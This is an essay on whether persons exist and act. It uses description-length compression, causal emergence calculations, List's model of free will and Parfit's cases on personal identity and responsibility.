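M is a model of some data D. L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the model, and L(D | M) is the number of further bits needed to recover the data exactly from the model. The best model is the one with the lowest total, L(M) + L(D | M).

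His example is the 16-bit string 0110111001101110. For simplicity, he ignores the bits needed for the instruction "repeat" and counts one bit for every digit that a model gets wrong.

| Model | Bits to state it | Wrong digits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "01" eight times | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| "01101111" twice | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| The whole string, copied out | 16 | 0 | 16 |

Repeating "01" is a short description but usually wrong, while the copy is always accurate but doesn't summarise anything. Writing "01101111" twice has the lowest total because it balances length against accuracy.

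But the best model is "01101110" written twice, which reproduces the string exactly and takes 8 bits. If we count one bit per mistake, a row of sixteen 1s takes only 7, one for the model and six for the zeros it gets wrong, although it tells us almost nothing about the string. One bit per mistake is too few, because to correct six digits we have to know which six. There are 8,008 ways of choosing six places out of sixteen, so we need about 13 bits. On this more realistic count, the row of 1s takes 14 bits, "01" eight times and "01101111" twice take 15 each, and the exact repetition still takes 8. The ranking depends on how we count mistakes, but once we have settled that, anyone can check it by arithmetic.

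The same arithmetic counts against one of Sebo's examples, someone who tends to keep promises to people who keep theirs and to break promises to people who don't. If there are equal numbers of both, the centre of these habits is a person who keeps half their promises. Someone who knew only this average would need one bit per promise to record whether it was kept, which is no better than guessing by tossing a coin. "Treats people as they treat him" takes slightly longer to state, but someone who also knows how the others behave could use it to predict most of the promises and would need to record only the exceptions, so the average misses the most useful pattern. Sebo expects his centres to be accurate enough for most practical purposes, which seems likelier for habits that vary a little than for habits that depend on whom the person is dealing with.

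Gładziejewski also uses description length to explain why people think of themselves as selves. According to the theory of predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts the signals from its senses and revises its model when its predictions are wrong. In an ideal code, more probable things have shorter descriptions, so the model with the shortest total description is also the most probable one given the data. Hunger, the feel of a keyboard and a long-standing habit of skipping breakfast are easier to predict if they have one lasting source. The brain therefore represents such a source, which we call "me".

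### When parts make up a whole

A rule about which descriptions are short is not yet a rule about which things exist. Nihilists recognise no wholes, while universalists say that any things whatever make up a further thing, so that a table and a man called Robin make up a "table-Robin". Petersen (2018), in *Composition as pattern*, looks for a principle that would give us the table and Robin but not the table-Robin. He suggests that things in one connected region make up a whole if they meet three conditions:

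- We can describe them in fewer bits than a part-by-part list would take.
- The same pattern doesn't continue into a larger region that contains them.
- Every patterned portion helps to shorten the description of the rest.

The table-Robin fails the last condition, because a description of Robin doesn't help describe the table. The middle condition deals with portions of a uniform thing, so half a lump of clay is not an object until somebody separates it from the rest.

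Bird (2023), in *Restricted Composition is Information Compression*, reaches a similar rule by thinking about fastening. Fastening two things together correlates their positions and movements, so each carries information about the other. On Bird's account, some things make up an object if relevant information about the object efficiently compresses information about them, and if dividing or enlarging the collection would spoil this compression.

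A human body does very well by this standard. Suppose a man with 36 trillion cells crosses a room, and ten bits are enough to record how far and in which direction one cell has moved. Recording every cell separately would take 360 trillion bits, or about 45 terabytes. A single ten-bit entry for the man is roughly right for all of them, even the blood cells circulating inside him. Corrections for his arms, breathing and circulation would take many more bits, but still far fewer than 360 trillion.

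Gładziejewski contrasts a cat with an object made up of the cat's whiskers, the crust of a pizza and the dust on a cupboard. The movement of the cat's paws helps to predict where its torso and tail will go, but the movement of its whiskers doesn't help to predict what happens to the crust or the dust. Describing the three things together therefore takes as many bits as describing them separately, plus a few more to record the grouping.

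These rules make precise what Beebee only suggested, that gloves and tigers differ from a two-headed couch-carrier because they support useful generalisations. Petersen also applies his second condition to the problem of the many. A lump of clay minus a few surface particles is not another lump, because the pattern continues into those particles. By the same reasoning, there would not be 1,024 bodies wherever ten skin cells are flaking off. If the condition also held for time, it would exclude Johnston's personites, since the pattern of a woman's life doesn't stop on the day before her holiday. Petersen hopes to extend his account to time and living things, but so far it covers only how things are at a single moment.

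These results have a drawback. When Petersen explained an early version to van Inwagen, van Inwagen pushed two quarters together on a table and asked whether he had just made a new thing. Petersen has to say yes, because once we have described one coin, we can describe the other by repeating ourselves, just as the second half of the 16-bit string adds almost nothing to the length of the description after the first. He thinks this is a minor drawback, and points out that van Inwagen doesn't believe in quarters at all.

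Movement doesn't always pick out the right things either. Beni (2024), in *Constraining the Compression*, gives the example of a man holding a candle, which most people would not count as part of a new object. But while he crosses the room, the candle and his coat move with him just as his thumb does. Over a whole day, we could use the man's position to predict where his thumb is much better than where his coat is. Bird's word "relevant" could exclude candles and coats, but someone then has to decide which information is relevant and over what period.

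Beni adds that compression can occur without composition. A map compresses information about a country, but the country's regions are not parts of the map. Sailors can steer a fleet by the stars of the Little Dipper without the ships and stars forming a single object, a "shipstar". He therefore requires that the parts cooperate to keep the whole alive, by maintaining its order and limiting how often its surroundings surprise it. The human body meets this requirement and the candle doesn't, but tables and stones no longer qualify either. This comes close to van Inwagen's view that only living things have parts, which may be acceptable to people who mainly want to know about persons.

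### Swapping pieces of two gliders

Even if a body is one object now, something has to make it the same object later. Gładziejewski explores this with a thought experiment modelled on Parfit's cases about personal identity. Two gliders, A and B, are crossing the grid. We pause the game, swap two of A's black cells for two of B's, and restart it. Everything carries on exactly as it would have, with a glider in each place. Gładziejewski thinks nothing in the grid could settle whether the glider in A's place is still A, except by an arbitrary decision, because a glider is nothing more than its pattern.

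The example shows that a pattern can continue without any lasting core. It is less convincing as a case where the question of identity has no answer. Cells in the Game of Life never move, so exchanging one black cell for another leaves the grid unchanged, and we could reasonably say the glider that follows A's path is A. Human bodies are different, because we could in principle follow particular atoms from one person to another. But bodies replace most of their atoms, and people don't think this makes them somebody else.

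Gładziejewski concludes that selves exist if a lasting regularity is enough to count as one, but not if a self has to be a substance, such as a soul or an *ātman*, that underlies all the changes in a person and keeps them the same person. He notes that philosophers have drawn both conclusions from predictive processing. He considers the conflict only apparent, since they agree about the brain and disagree about what "real" should require.

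His argument is about selves, but it is easier to accept for persons. Many people have used "self" to mean a soul, whereas a person is supposed to have a body that changes and a mind that develops, and we don't expect either to contain an unchanging core.

However, what Gładziejewski calls a self is a pattern in sensory signals. He accepts that a brain in a vat with the same signals would have the same patterns, and that the doors in its virtual world would be as real as ours. The brain would also have the same self. A person in the ordinary sense needs more than this, such as arms to keep a promise to help you move house. To support belief in persons, we also need patterns that we can measure from the outside, like the one in the 36 trillion cells.

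### Rival patterns

Data can usually be compressed in more than one way. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on what comes next in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts that it will often be wrong. Brown has found a more complicated one that is wrong only 5 percent of the time, and tells Jones that the simple pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that he is getting rich too, with much less work. Both can keep winning if they allow for their errors when they set the odds, and Dennett concludes that both patterns are real.

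Dennett thinks the same can happen when we interpret people. Jones and Brown might both predict a woman, Ella, very well by attributing beliefs and desires to her, yet disagree about whether she will kill herself. If she does, Jones can treat this as one of the errors he allowed for, just as Brown did when Ella unexpectedly ordered the lobster. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs, and that the choice of pattern is then up to the observer.

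Beni uses this passage against Bird, who says that whether information is compressed is an objective matter, not one of perspective or interest. But the passage is compatible with Bird's claim if we separate finding a pattern from choosing one. A walker and a geologist need different maps of the same hill, but neither map can accurately show a river where there is none. Similarly, Jones chooses which pattern to bet on according to his purposes, but he can't get rich by betting on a pattern that isn't there.

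Jones and Brown disagree about what Ella believes, but they agree that there is a person, Ella, whose actions they are predicting. Without her, they would have to predict the steak, the lobster and the trip to the restaurant separately. So the possibility of rival interpretations gives us more reason to doubt that every question about a person's mind has an answer than to doubt that the person exists.

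Petersen identifies a more basic kind of relativity. How far we can compress a string depends on the computer that has to reproduce it. For any string, even a million random digits, someone could build a computer that stores the string and prints it whenever it receives a single 1. For that computer, the string is highly compressible.

Petersen replies that a small, simple computer without such stored answers is a more natural standard. Any ordinary general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given a program of a certain fixed length, so their measures cannot differ by more than that length. This limit doesn't help with the 16-bit string, because the program would be much longer than the string. But for a body that takes hundreds of trillions of bits to describe cell by cell, a program of a few thousand bits makes no difference. So the choice of computer could decide whether some tiny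 cluster of particles counts as an object, but it would hardly affect whether a human being does.

### What a nihilist can accept

A nihilist can agree with all these calculations and say that "there is a glider" is a short way of saying that some cells are on and arranged gliderwise. The short description works because of how the cells are arranged, and they would be arranged the same way whether or not they made up a further thing.

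Gładziejewski argues that perception favours ordinary objects because a model of the world that contains cats compresses our sensory signals better than one that contains whisker-crust-dust objects. This is a good reason to reject the universalist view that both kinds of object are equally real. But the nihilist's model, which contains atoms arranged catwise instead of cats, makes exactly the same predictions as the model with cats. If the nihilist abbreviates "atoms arranged catwise" to "cat", the two models are also practically the same length.

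Compression is more of a problem for the view that we group things into persons merely by convention. It explains why the grouping is useful, as Vasubandhu said it was, without assuming the Personalists' extra fact that certain elements simply belong together. Ruth's memories, her intentions and the movements of her feet predict one another, but none of them predicts much about the movements of the bus driver's feet. These correlations do not depend on our choice of the word "person". An eliminativist can accept this and still say that persons are only conventionally real, but very little about the grouping would then depend on convention.

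Dennett thought that a pattern could do more than shorten a description. In his example, a sign reading "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. The difference depends much more on what people believe when they see the sign than on the colour of the letters. He holds that anyone who discovers such a regularity has discovered a causal power. Merricks could accept this, since he thinks that people cause things through their conscious minds. But someone could extend his argument about baseballs to people, as Dorr's parallel version does, and answer that atoms arranged as readers cause the whole effect. Whether this regularity gives people a power of their own therefore depends on what we require of a cause.

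Asked whether his view was a kind of realism, Dennett replied that "the view itself is clearer than either of the labels". Petersen is similarly relaxed. He concedes that philosophers who want a more "heavyweight" account of existence, one that doesn't depend on any describer, seem to be stuck with nihilism, universalism or perhaps van Inwagen's view with vague existence. Compression can't show that persons exist if a person must be something over and above a well-organised body and mind to be real. But if it is enough that describing and predicting the same events without persons would take vastly more information, then persons exist and are as real as cats and tables.

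## Calculations of cause and choice at the level of persons

Describing events in terms of persons might be useful even if persons never cause any of them. The complex-systems researchers Jansma and Hoel (2025) object in *Engineering Emergence* that a high-level description that only compresses successfully is no more than a convenience for an observer. People usually think of themselves as more than a convenient description. Ruth believes that she got out of bed because she decided to, and that she could have stayed there. If the atoms in her body determine everything it does, both beliefs look doubtful. Several philosophers and scientists have used exact models to defend such beliefs.

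### Kim's exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim, an American philosopher of mind, argued that if a decision is distinct from the events in the brain, it causes nothing. Applied to Ruth, the argument runs:

1. Ruth's decision depends on an event in her brain, so that the brain event could not have happened without the decision.
2. The decision is nevertheless distinct from the brain event.
3. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
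4. So the movement of Ruth's legs has a sufficient physical cause, such as the event in her brain.
5. An event with one sufficient cause has no other distinct cause at the same time, unless it is overdetermined, as when two bullets hit a man's heart at once.
6. The movement of Ruth's legs is not overdetermined in that way.
7. So Ruth's decision did not cause her legs to move.

Her decision could not cause a later thought either, such as her relief at being up. The relief depends on its own brain event, which also has a sufficient physical cause. Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017) explains the idea behind step 5 by saying that causal power at two scales would be "twice what the world needs".

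Merricks's argument about the baseball has a similar structure but concerns objects, while Kim's concerns mental events. So Kim's argument is a problem even for someone who is sure that people exist.

Kim himself rejected step 2 for states such as beliefs and decisions. If the decision is the brain event, there is no second cause to exclude. A reductionist about persons can accept this. Many philosophers hesitate because Ruth could make the same decision tomorrow with her neurons in a different state, which makes it hard to identify the decision with one kind of brain event.

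The argument also seems to prove too much. If it were right, Hoel (2025) points out in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, all causal power would belong to the smallest scale, leaving none for most of what scientists study. Wilson (2024), in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, observes that many large things at least seem to have effects of their own. According to *Questioning, Rather Than Solving, the Problem of Higher-Level Causation*, Wilson thinks only two strategies can answer the problem. Either large things have new powers, as in the emergentist reading of the Buddhist Personalists, or they have only some of the powers of whatever they depend on.

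### Which fact makes the difference

Hoel gives the example of a thermostat that reads 20°C. The exact positions and speeds of the particles in the room are sufficient for this reading, but they are not necessary, because countless other arrangements at the same temperature would have produced it too. A different temperature would have changed the reading. So the temperature, and not the exact arrangement of the particles, made the difference.

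The philosopher James Woodward holds that, roughly, one thing causes another if an intervention that changed the first would also change the second. Christian List and Peter Menzies similarly hold that one thing causes another if the second would occur when the first does and would not occur otherwise. Ruth would still have got up if one of her neurons had fired a millisecond later, but not if she had decided to stay in bed. On this account, her decision caused the movement, while the exact state of her brain was sufficient for it but did not make the difference. Step 5 is then false, because a sufficient physical cause does not exclude a distinct difference-maker.

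Woodward rejects the objection that a fair test would change the decision while holding the brain fixed. Step 1 makes such a test impossible, and he argues that we should not demand it when one thing depends on another in this way. Nobody tests the effect of a room's temperature by changing it while keeping every particle as it was.

The best description of a cause depends on the effect. Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, use the example of a penalty kick. We may need a precise description of the cause to predict exactly where the ball will hit the goal, but a goalkeeper who only needs to know whether it will go left or right can use a much coarser one. Likewise, Ruth's decision explains why she got up, but not why her left heel landed exactly where it did. List and Menzies accept that if a tiny change in the brain would have altered the effect, the physical detail is the difference-maker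 after all.

Yang (2013), in *Eliminativism, interventionism and the Overdetermination Argument*, uses an interventionist theory of causation against Merricks. He argues that Merricks never says what causation is, which leaves "overdetermination" ambiguous. According to Yang, the principle behind the argument about baseballs is false if we understand the term as an interventionist would, and one of the key premises is false on the only other reading he finds available.

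Someone who agrees with Kim can reply that making a difference is not enough to be a cause. A gardener's failure to water a plant makes a difference to whether it dies, but the failure doesn't push or pull anything. If a cause must push or pull, perhaps only physical events qualify. But Ruth wants to know whether her getting up depended on her decision, and that is a question about difference-making.

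Eliminativists can accept her answer and restate it. On their view, the atoms arranged as Ruth made the difference by being in one of the many states we call "deciding to get up". The decision is still a cause on this account, but that doesn't settle whether a single thing made the decision.

### Measuring causes in bits

Hoel, a neuroscientist, has tried to show by calculation that a high-level description can capture causes better than a complete low-level one. In Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, the measure is "effective information". We put a system into each of its possible states with equal probability and ask how much its state tells us about the next one:

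EI = H(E) − H(E | C)

E is the next state (the effect), C is the present state (the cause), and H is uncertainty in bits. H(E) is our uncertainty about the next state before we know the present one, and H(E | C) is the uncertainty that remains once we know it.

His simplest example is a system with eight states. From any of the first seven, it moves at random to one of those seven, possibly the same one. From the eighth, it always stays where it is. If we start the system in each state equally often, all eight next states are equally likely, so H(E) is 3 bits. The uncertainty about the next state is log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits, when the system starts in one of the first seven, which happens 7/8 of the time, and zero when it starts in the eighth. So H(E | C) is 7/8 × 2.81, or about 2.46 bits, and the effective information is 3 − 2.46, or about 0.54 bits.

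We can treat the seven wandering states as a single group, A, and the eighth as B. A always leads to A and B to B. If we start in each group equally often, we have 1 bit of uncertainty about the next group before we learn the starting group and none after, so the effective information is 1 bit. Hoel calls this gain from grouping "causal emergence". He compares it to the error-correcting codes that let a phone work over a noisy line, because the groups are reliable even though the states within them are not.

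### Using the same weights at both levels

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, thinks the gain comes from how Hoel sets up the comparison. In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, he points out that the two calculations give the starting states different probabilities. When the eight states are equally likely, the system starts in group A seven times out of eight, but when the two groups are equally likely, it starts there only half the time.

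If we give the two groups equal weight, the eighth state has probability 1/2 and each of the other seven has probability 1/14. For the eight states, H(E) is then about 2.40 bits and H(E | C) about 1.40, so their effective information is also 1 bit. If we instead keep the eight states equally likely, group A has probability 7/8 and the effective information for the groups is only 0.54 bits.

| Starting weights | Eight states | Two groups |
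|---|---|---|
| Equal for the eight states | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| Equal for the two groups | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel's gain comes from comparing the upper left figure with the lower right one. When the weights are the same, the groups never do better than the exact states, because anyone who knows the exact state can work out the group.

In *A primer on causal emergence*, Hoel replies that matching the weights makes no sense as a way of studying causes. To find out whether a switch controls a light, we flip it up and down equally often. If we had to weight each position by its number of microscopic states, we would have to count the atoms in the switch.

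This is a good reason to give the switch's two positions equal weight in an experiment, but it doesn't show that the coarse description reveals causation that the fine one misses. An experimenter who sets the switch to each position equally often also puts its atoms into various states with certain probabilities, and a complete description of the experiment in terms of atoms would include at least as much information.

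Eberhardt and Lee add that the investigator chooses the equal weights, which may have nothing to do with how the system behaves. They also object that the averages can hide real differences, and compare this with the history of research on cholesterol. Total cholesterol combines two types, and if these have opposite effects on heart disease, the effect of raising the total depends on which type increased.

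In one of their examples, the first of three states leads to the third with probability 0.2, and the second leads to the third with probability 0.1. Hoel's method still merges the first two states, because merging them raises the effective information from 0.6787 to 0.6788 bits. It would be a similar mistake to treat two of a person's states of mind as one decision when they tend to lead to different actions.

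Aaronson accepts that there are causes above the level of atoms. He says he scratched his nose because it itched, and a reductionist has no reason to deny it. But he rejects the claim that such causes are surprising or that they refute reductionism.

### A newer version of the theory

*Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (Comolatti and Hoel, 2022) examines over a dozen measures from philosophy, statistics, psychology and genetics. It finds cases of causal emergence with all of them, so the effect is not limited to effective information. Hoel's 2025 theory starts from determinism and specificity, which these measures share. A description scores well on determinism if each state reliably leads to the same effect, and on specificity if different states lead to different effects. The overall score is determinism plus specificity minus 1.

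This is the effective information divided by the maximum possible for a description with the same number of states. That maximum is 3 bits for eight states and 1 bit for two groups. In the example, the value is 0.54/3, or 0.18, for the eight states and 1 for the two groups.

Hoel says that in the new theory the gain no longer depends on using equal weights. The example supports this, since with the weights that gave 1 bit at both levels, the eight states score 1/3 and the groups still score 1. But the scores differ only because we divide by different maximums. Both descriptions carry the same bit, and the eight-state description also includes distinctions within group A that make no difference to what happens next. The score therefore seems to measure how well a description is matched to its effects, as "20°C" is well matched to the thermostat. That is useful to know, but it doesn't establish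 Hoel's stronger claim that higher scales contribute additional causal power.

Jansma and Hoel extend the theory to every possible way of grouping a system's states. A grouping gets credit only if it scores higher than all the finer groupings that lead up to it. In one system with six states, the complete description scores 0.63. Sorting the states into suitable pairs raises this to 0.84, while another grouping of the same size scores 0.13. Leaving out detail can therefore raise or lower the score.

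Jansma and Hoel say that their new theory escapes earlier mathematical criticisms, which is at least partly true of the complaint about weights. Eberhardt and Lee's worry about merging unlike states is harder to dismiss. Jansma and Hoel no longer require a grouping to preserve the behaviour of the underlying system, though they report that imposing this requirement made no significant difference to their results. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) describes other recent work with a stricter approach, which also requires the groups to predict the underlying states to a set accuracy.

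Hoel acknowledges another limit. If every state at the lowest level leads to exactly one next state, and no two lead to the same one, that level already has a perfect score and grouping cannot improve on it. Classical mechanics is like this, because the present state of an isolated system fixes both its future and its past. So if atoms determine everything in this way, causal emergence does not answer Kim. Hoel responds that the condition would hold only for a model of the entire universe, and that nothing outside such a model could intervene on it. A brain is not isolated, since heat, light and sound constantly disturb it. But if this outside influence is what makes the brain's behaviour uncertain, the gain from grouping depends on leaving part of the world out of the description.

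Hoel also connects the theory with freedom, proposing in *Now published* that a scientific definition of free will should require a person's psychological states to contribute more to their behaviour than smaller-scale states do. The proposal is clear and testable. But even if Ruth's psychological states did contribute more, they might leave her only one thing to do, so meeting this requirement would not show that she had alternatives.

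### Alternatives for an agent

A familiar argument for the incompatibility of free will and determinism is that free will requires an agent to have more than one possible course of action, and determinism leaves only one. List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, accepts that free will requires this but denies that determinism rules it out.

He also rejects the easier answer that Ruth could have stayed in bed if she *would have* stayed there had she tried. Someone whose obsession prevented them from ever trying to act differently would pass this test, but we would not normally say that they could have done otherwise.

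A simplified model with four physical states shows how his own view works. In states a1 and a2, Ruth is lying awake, wanting both to stay warm and to save her tooth. The two states differ only in the positions of a few ions in her brain. In state b she is up, and in state c she has gone back to sleep. The model's laws of physics are deterministic, so a1 always leads to b, and a2 always leads to c.

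Psychological descriptions, however, leave out individual ions, so a1 and a2 count as the same state, A, in which Ruth has certain beliefs and desires. At the physical level, there are two possible histories, a1 then b and a2 then c, neither of which branches. At the psychological level, the histories are A then b and A then c, which start the same and then diverge. List calls an action possible for an agent if it happens in at least one possible history that is psychologically the same as the actual one up to the time in question. By this definition, Ruth can get up and can also stay in bed.

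List defends the psychological level as the right one by appealing to how scientists explain human behaviour. He thinks we should believe in whatever our best theories of a subject require, and that the best theories of human action are developed forms of decision theory, which treat people as having a set of options. Adding or removing an option can change what the theory predicts even if nobody would have chosen that option. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List therefore argues that free will is real because we can't explain what people do without it.

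He also draws on the linguist Angelika Kratzer, who holds that "can" always means "can, in view of" something. "We can't fly to Paris" may be true in view of our budget and false in view of the timetable. List thinks that when we ask whether Brutus could have spared Caesar, we mean in view of Brutus's capacities as an agent, not the complete physical history of the world.

### Whether the alternatives are only ignorance

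Ruth is always in either a1 or a2, never in a third, neutral state. If she is in a1, she will get up. So, the objection goes, she appears to have alternatives only because we have ignored the detail that settles what she will do. List anticipates critics who will say that he has "defined into existence" a freedom that merely reflects the limits of psychology.

He answers that beliefs and desires also appear only at the psychological level, and few people doubt that they are real. It would be inconsistent to accept beliefs but reject alternatives for that reason. This answers the charge of ignorance in one sense, because A is a state of Ruth, not of anyone's knowledge. Someone who knew the state of every ion in her brain could still agree that her beliefs and desires were compatible with either action.

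But this kind of branching is easy to find. A tossed coin, described only as spinning in the air, can land heads or tails even if the physical facts already determine which, and nobody thinks the coin has a choice. List can reply that the coin has no beliefs or desires. He also separates what is possible for an agent from what the agent can endorse. Martin Luther could have withdrawn his criticism of the Church, but only standing by it fitted his convictions. This is a sensible account of Luther, but it distinguishes him from the coin mainly by his convictions, which determinism never threatened.

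Other critics say that the two levels can't be kept apart. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* describes an "atomic slit case" meant to show how physical information bears on what is possible for an agent. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) offers a probabilistic model in which physical determinism rules out doing otherwise. The model is based on assumptions that List accepts.

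The four states show why this is a worry. Suppose the probability that Ruth stays in bed is one half given A, but zero given both A and a1. List can reply that adding a1 changes the question from what Ruth can do to what her atoms can do. But if she consists of those atoms, it is hard to see why facts about them should be irrelevant to what *she* can do.

I think both probabilities are correct but answer different questions. If we want to know whether fear, an obsession or a locked door left Ruth with only one option, we should look at A. If we want to know whether anything before her decision made it inevitable, we should look at a1, and on that question List's model gives the same answer as the traditional argument.

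His view also depends on how psychology develops. He grants that if psychologists found that people's beliefs, desires and circumstances always fixed what they did, people would not have the alternatives he defends. He thinks this unlikely, because factors such as genes and upbringing explain only part of the differences in behaviour. But theories improve by dividing states that used to look alike. If a better psychologist could tell that Ruth was slightly sleepier in a2 than in a1, A would become two states, and this alternative would disappear.

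### Preferences as summaries

All these models assume that preferences exist, and an eliminativist can doubt that too. Suppose a man eats dinner at six every day. We can sum this up by saying that he prefers to eat at six. But if "preference" is only a name for the pattern, and the pattern already includes Tuesday's dinner, then saying that the preference caused him to eat at six on Tuesday explains nothing.

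People also do not always behave as though they had one settled preference. A man will run out of a burning building but take no interest in cryonics, the freezing of bodies after death in the hope of reviving them later. It may be simpler to say that fire makes people run and the thought of old age does not make them sign up for cryonics than to assume that he has a single attitude to death which guides all his decisions. Someone would need that assumption to conclude either that he must really want cryonics, since he is so afraid of dying, or that he can't be very afraid of dying, since he doesn't want cryonics.

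One reply is that a preference can be real without being located in any one place. The information that a dot in a compressed digital photograph is red may be spread over many bits, none of which encodes only that, but the dot really is red. In the same way, the man's preference for an early dinner may be real even if no single neuron stores it. Another reply is that anyone who wants to abandon the concept of preferences should offer a better way to predict what people do than attributing preferences to them.

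We can decide particular cases by looking at difference-making. A mere summary covers only what someone has already done, but a preference should also make a difference in new circumstances. Suppose the man moves to a city where restaurants open at eight. If he rents a flat with a kitchen so that he can eat at six, his preference explains a choice that was not part of his old routine. If he cheerfully eats at eight, he may only have been following the habits of his household.

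A robot that fires a laser at anything blue seems to want to rid the world of blue things. But if we stick blue film over its camera, it fires at everything, which is a poor way to achieve that goal. The goal was only our summary of how the robot behaved in ordinary conditions. Likewise, the man who avoids fires and cryonics may turn out to have several separate attitudes to death. We would then have learned something about his preferences, but this would not show that he has none.

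### From eight states to a brain

Formal models are good for testing whether claims about choice are consistent. The four-state model proves that psychological histories can branch even when the underlying physical histories do not. The calculation with matching weights shows how much of a result came from an easily overlooked assumption. But in both cases somebody chose beforehand which states to group together, so we would have to study real brains to learn whether their states form groups that correspond to decisions.

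So far the calculations have covered only tiny systems. There are 4,140 ways to group eight states, and Jansma and Hoel checked all of them for systems of that size. For networks of 40 states, they had to sample the possibilities. To apply their method to Ruth, they would need to know which of her brain states lead to which others, and no one is close to knowing that.

There is rougher evidence in ordinary life. Ruth's sister can usually get her out of bed by mentioning that the dentist charges for missed appointments. Her sister knows nothing about Ruth's neurons, which will be in a different state each time. The reminder changes what Ruth believes about the cost of staying in bed, and Ruth's legs move as a result.

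## Responsibility, desert and promises without persons

Ruth's decision can affect what her legs do, but for anyone to blame her for it next year, there must still be someone to blame. Punishment, gratitude and promises all assume a link between whoever acted in the past and whoever is here now. In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Parfit (1984) asked what this link consists of and whether it can support everything people base on it.

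### Travelling to Mars

Parfit imagines a machine, the Scanner, that destroys his body while recording the exact state of every cell. The record reaches Mars in three minutes, and a machine there uses it to build a copy, or Replica, out of new matter. The man who wakes on Mars remembers Parfit's life and has the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. Some people regard this as a fast way to travel. Others think that Parfit dies and somebody exactly like him takes his place.

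Later he tries a new Scanner that leaves his original body intact on Earth, and he talks to his Replica on a screen. The new machine has damaged his heart, so he will die within days, while the Replica can expect another forty years. They seem to be two different people, since neither feels anything when someone pinches the other. Parfit thinks having a Replica is about as good as ordinary survival, although it is natural to conclude that the man on Earth faces something almost as bad as ordinary death.

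He defends this by imagining that he is one of identical triplets and that an accident fatally injures his body and his two brothers' brains. Surgeons transplant half of his brain into each brother's body. Both patients wake up believing that they are Parfit, with his character and apparent memories. People have survived with only half a brain, so he would survive if one transplant worked and the other half were destroyed. It would be strange if he died because both worked ("How could a double success be a failure?"). But he can't be both patients, since they could play tennis against each other, and nothing makes him one rather than the other.

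Parfit answers that we already know everything there is to know. In 1881 the French Socialist Party split. Someone who knew everything its members did could still ask whether the old party had ceased to exist or had survived as one of the new ones, but they would have nothing left to discover. Similarly, once we know that each patient has half of Parfit's brain and is psychologically continuous with him, "Which one is he?" is an empty question. He thinks the best description is that he is neither of them, and that this doesn't matter, because his relation to each contains everything that makes survival worth having.

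Parfit says that persons exist only in the way nations do, and that their identity over time involves no "deep further fact" beyond the physical and psychological ones. He argues partly from imagined cases, such as dividing a whole brain. Surgeons will probably never be able to do this, and Quine doubted that our words have definite implications for situations so unlike those we use them in. Parfit replies that the cases bring out what people believe about themselves, not only about words. They do show that many of us expect a definite answer to "Will that be me?" even when we know all the other facts.

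### A robbery and an arrest forty years later

Suppose Owen, aged 24, robs a post office and breaks the wrist of Joan, the clerk. When he is 64 and a retired gardener, a fingerprint leads the police to him. How much of the link between the robber and the gardener is left?

Parfit distinguishes psychological connectedness from psychological continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a character trait, and it comes in degrees. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Connectedness is strong if at least half as many direct links hold from one day to the next as in nearly everyone's life.

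Suppose, using invented figures, that each day Owen loses one in ten thousand of the memories, intentions and traits he still has from the time of the robbery. Almost all of them carry over from any day to the next, so there is complete continuity between the robber and the gardener. But after forty years, or about 14,600 days, he has only 23 percent of them left, so the connectedness between the two has fallen by more than three-quarters.

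On what Parfit calls the extreme claim, only a deep further fact could make Owen deserve punishment, and since there is no such fact, he deserves none. The forty years make no difference, because he would have deserved none even if the police had caught him on the post office steps. The claim also implies that at 24 he had no more reason to worry about the suffering of the old man who might one day go to prison than about a stranger's, though he may have cared, as most people would.

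The moderate claim is that psychological connections are enough to give us a reason for special concern about our own future. Parfit describes a parallel view about desert, on which Owen can deserve punishment at 64, but less than he did at 24, because he is less closely connected to the robber. Parfit compares a criminal's later self to an accomplice, whose guilt depends on how far he was involved in the crime. He thinks a ninety-year-old Nobel Peace Prize winner who confesses to injuring a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty may no longer deserve any punishment.

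Parfit grants that the crime is just as much Owen's now as it was then, but thinks this truth is too trivial to settle anything. He imagines leaving most of his money to his children and less to his cousins. The cousins could say, truly in one sense, that they are just as much his relatives as the children are. But this gives them no claim to an equal share, because what matters is how close the relation is.

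The prizewinner may not be the best example, because he has improved as well as changed. If he had grown crueller every year, he might be just as weakly connected to the twenty-year-old, but we would probably be less inclined to let him off. Our leniency may therefore be a response to his reform rather than to the lost connections. Parfit says that loss of memory alone does not seem enough to remove guilt, and that it matters how and why someone's character changed.

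Parfit finds both the extreme and the moderate claims defensible and knows of no argument that refutes either, although he rejects the extreme ones. Much depends on whether desert can survive the loss of a belief that seemed to support it. Biologists gave up the idea of a vital force without concluding that nothing is alive. But when people stopped believing in witchcraft, they concluded that nobody had ever deserved to be burned for it. Supporters of the extreme claim think we should give up desert too, while moderates think we can keep it, as we kept the idea of life.

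### Pressing the wrong button

Stone tries to show that the moderate position is unstable. He imagines a machine that wipes all memory and character from a patient's brain and restores them three seconds later. If the doctor presses button A, the machine uses a recording it has just made. If the doctor presses button B, it uses instructions that its computer generated at random a year ago and that, by an extraordinary coincidence, match the recording exactly. With button B, the patient's old personality doesn't cause the new one, so there is no psychological connectedness between them.

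Stone then supposes that we find Hitler alive and learn that he once had this treatment. He knows that his apparent memories of his crimes are accurate, and he begs for forgiveness. It would be absurd to tell him that his remorse is misplaced because somebody pressed B. So Stone argues that connectedness isn't what makes people responsible. He finds no other relation to replace it, and concludes that if personal identity isn't what matters, nothing does.

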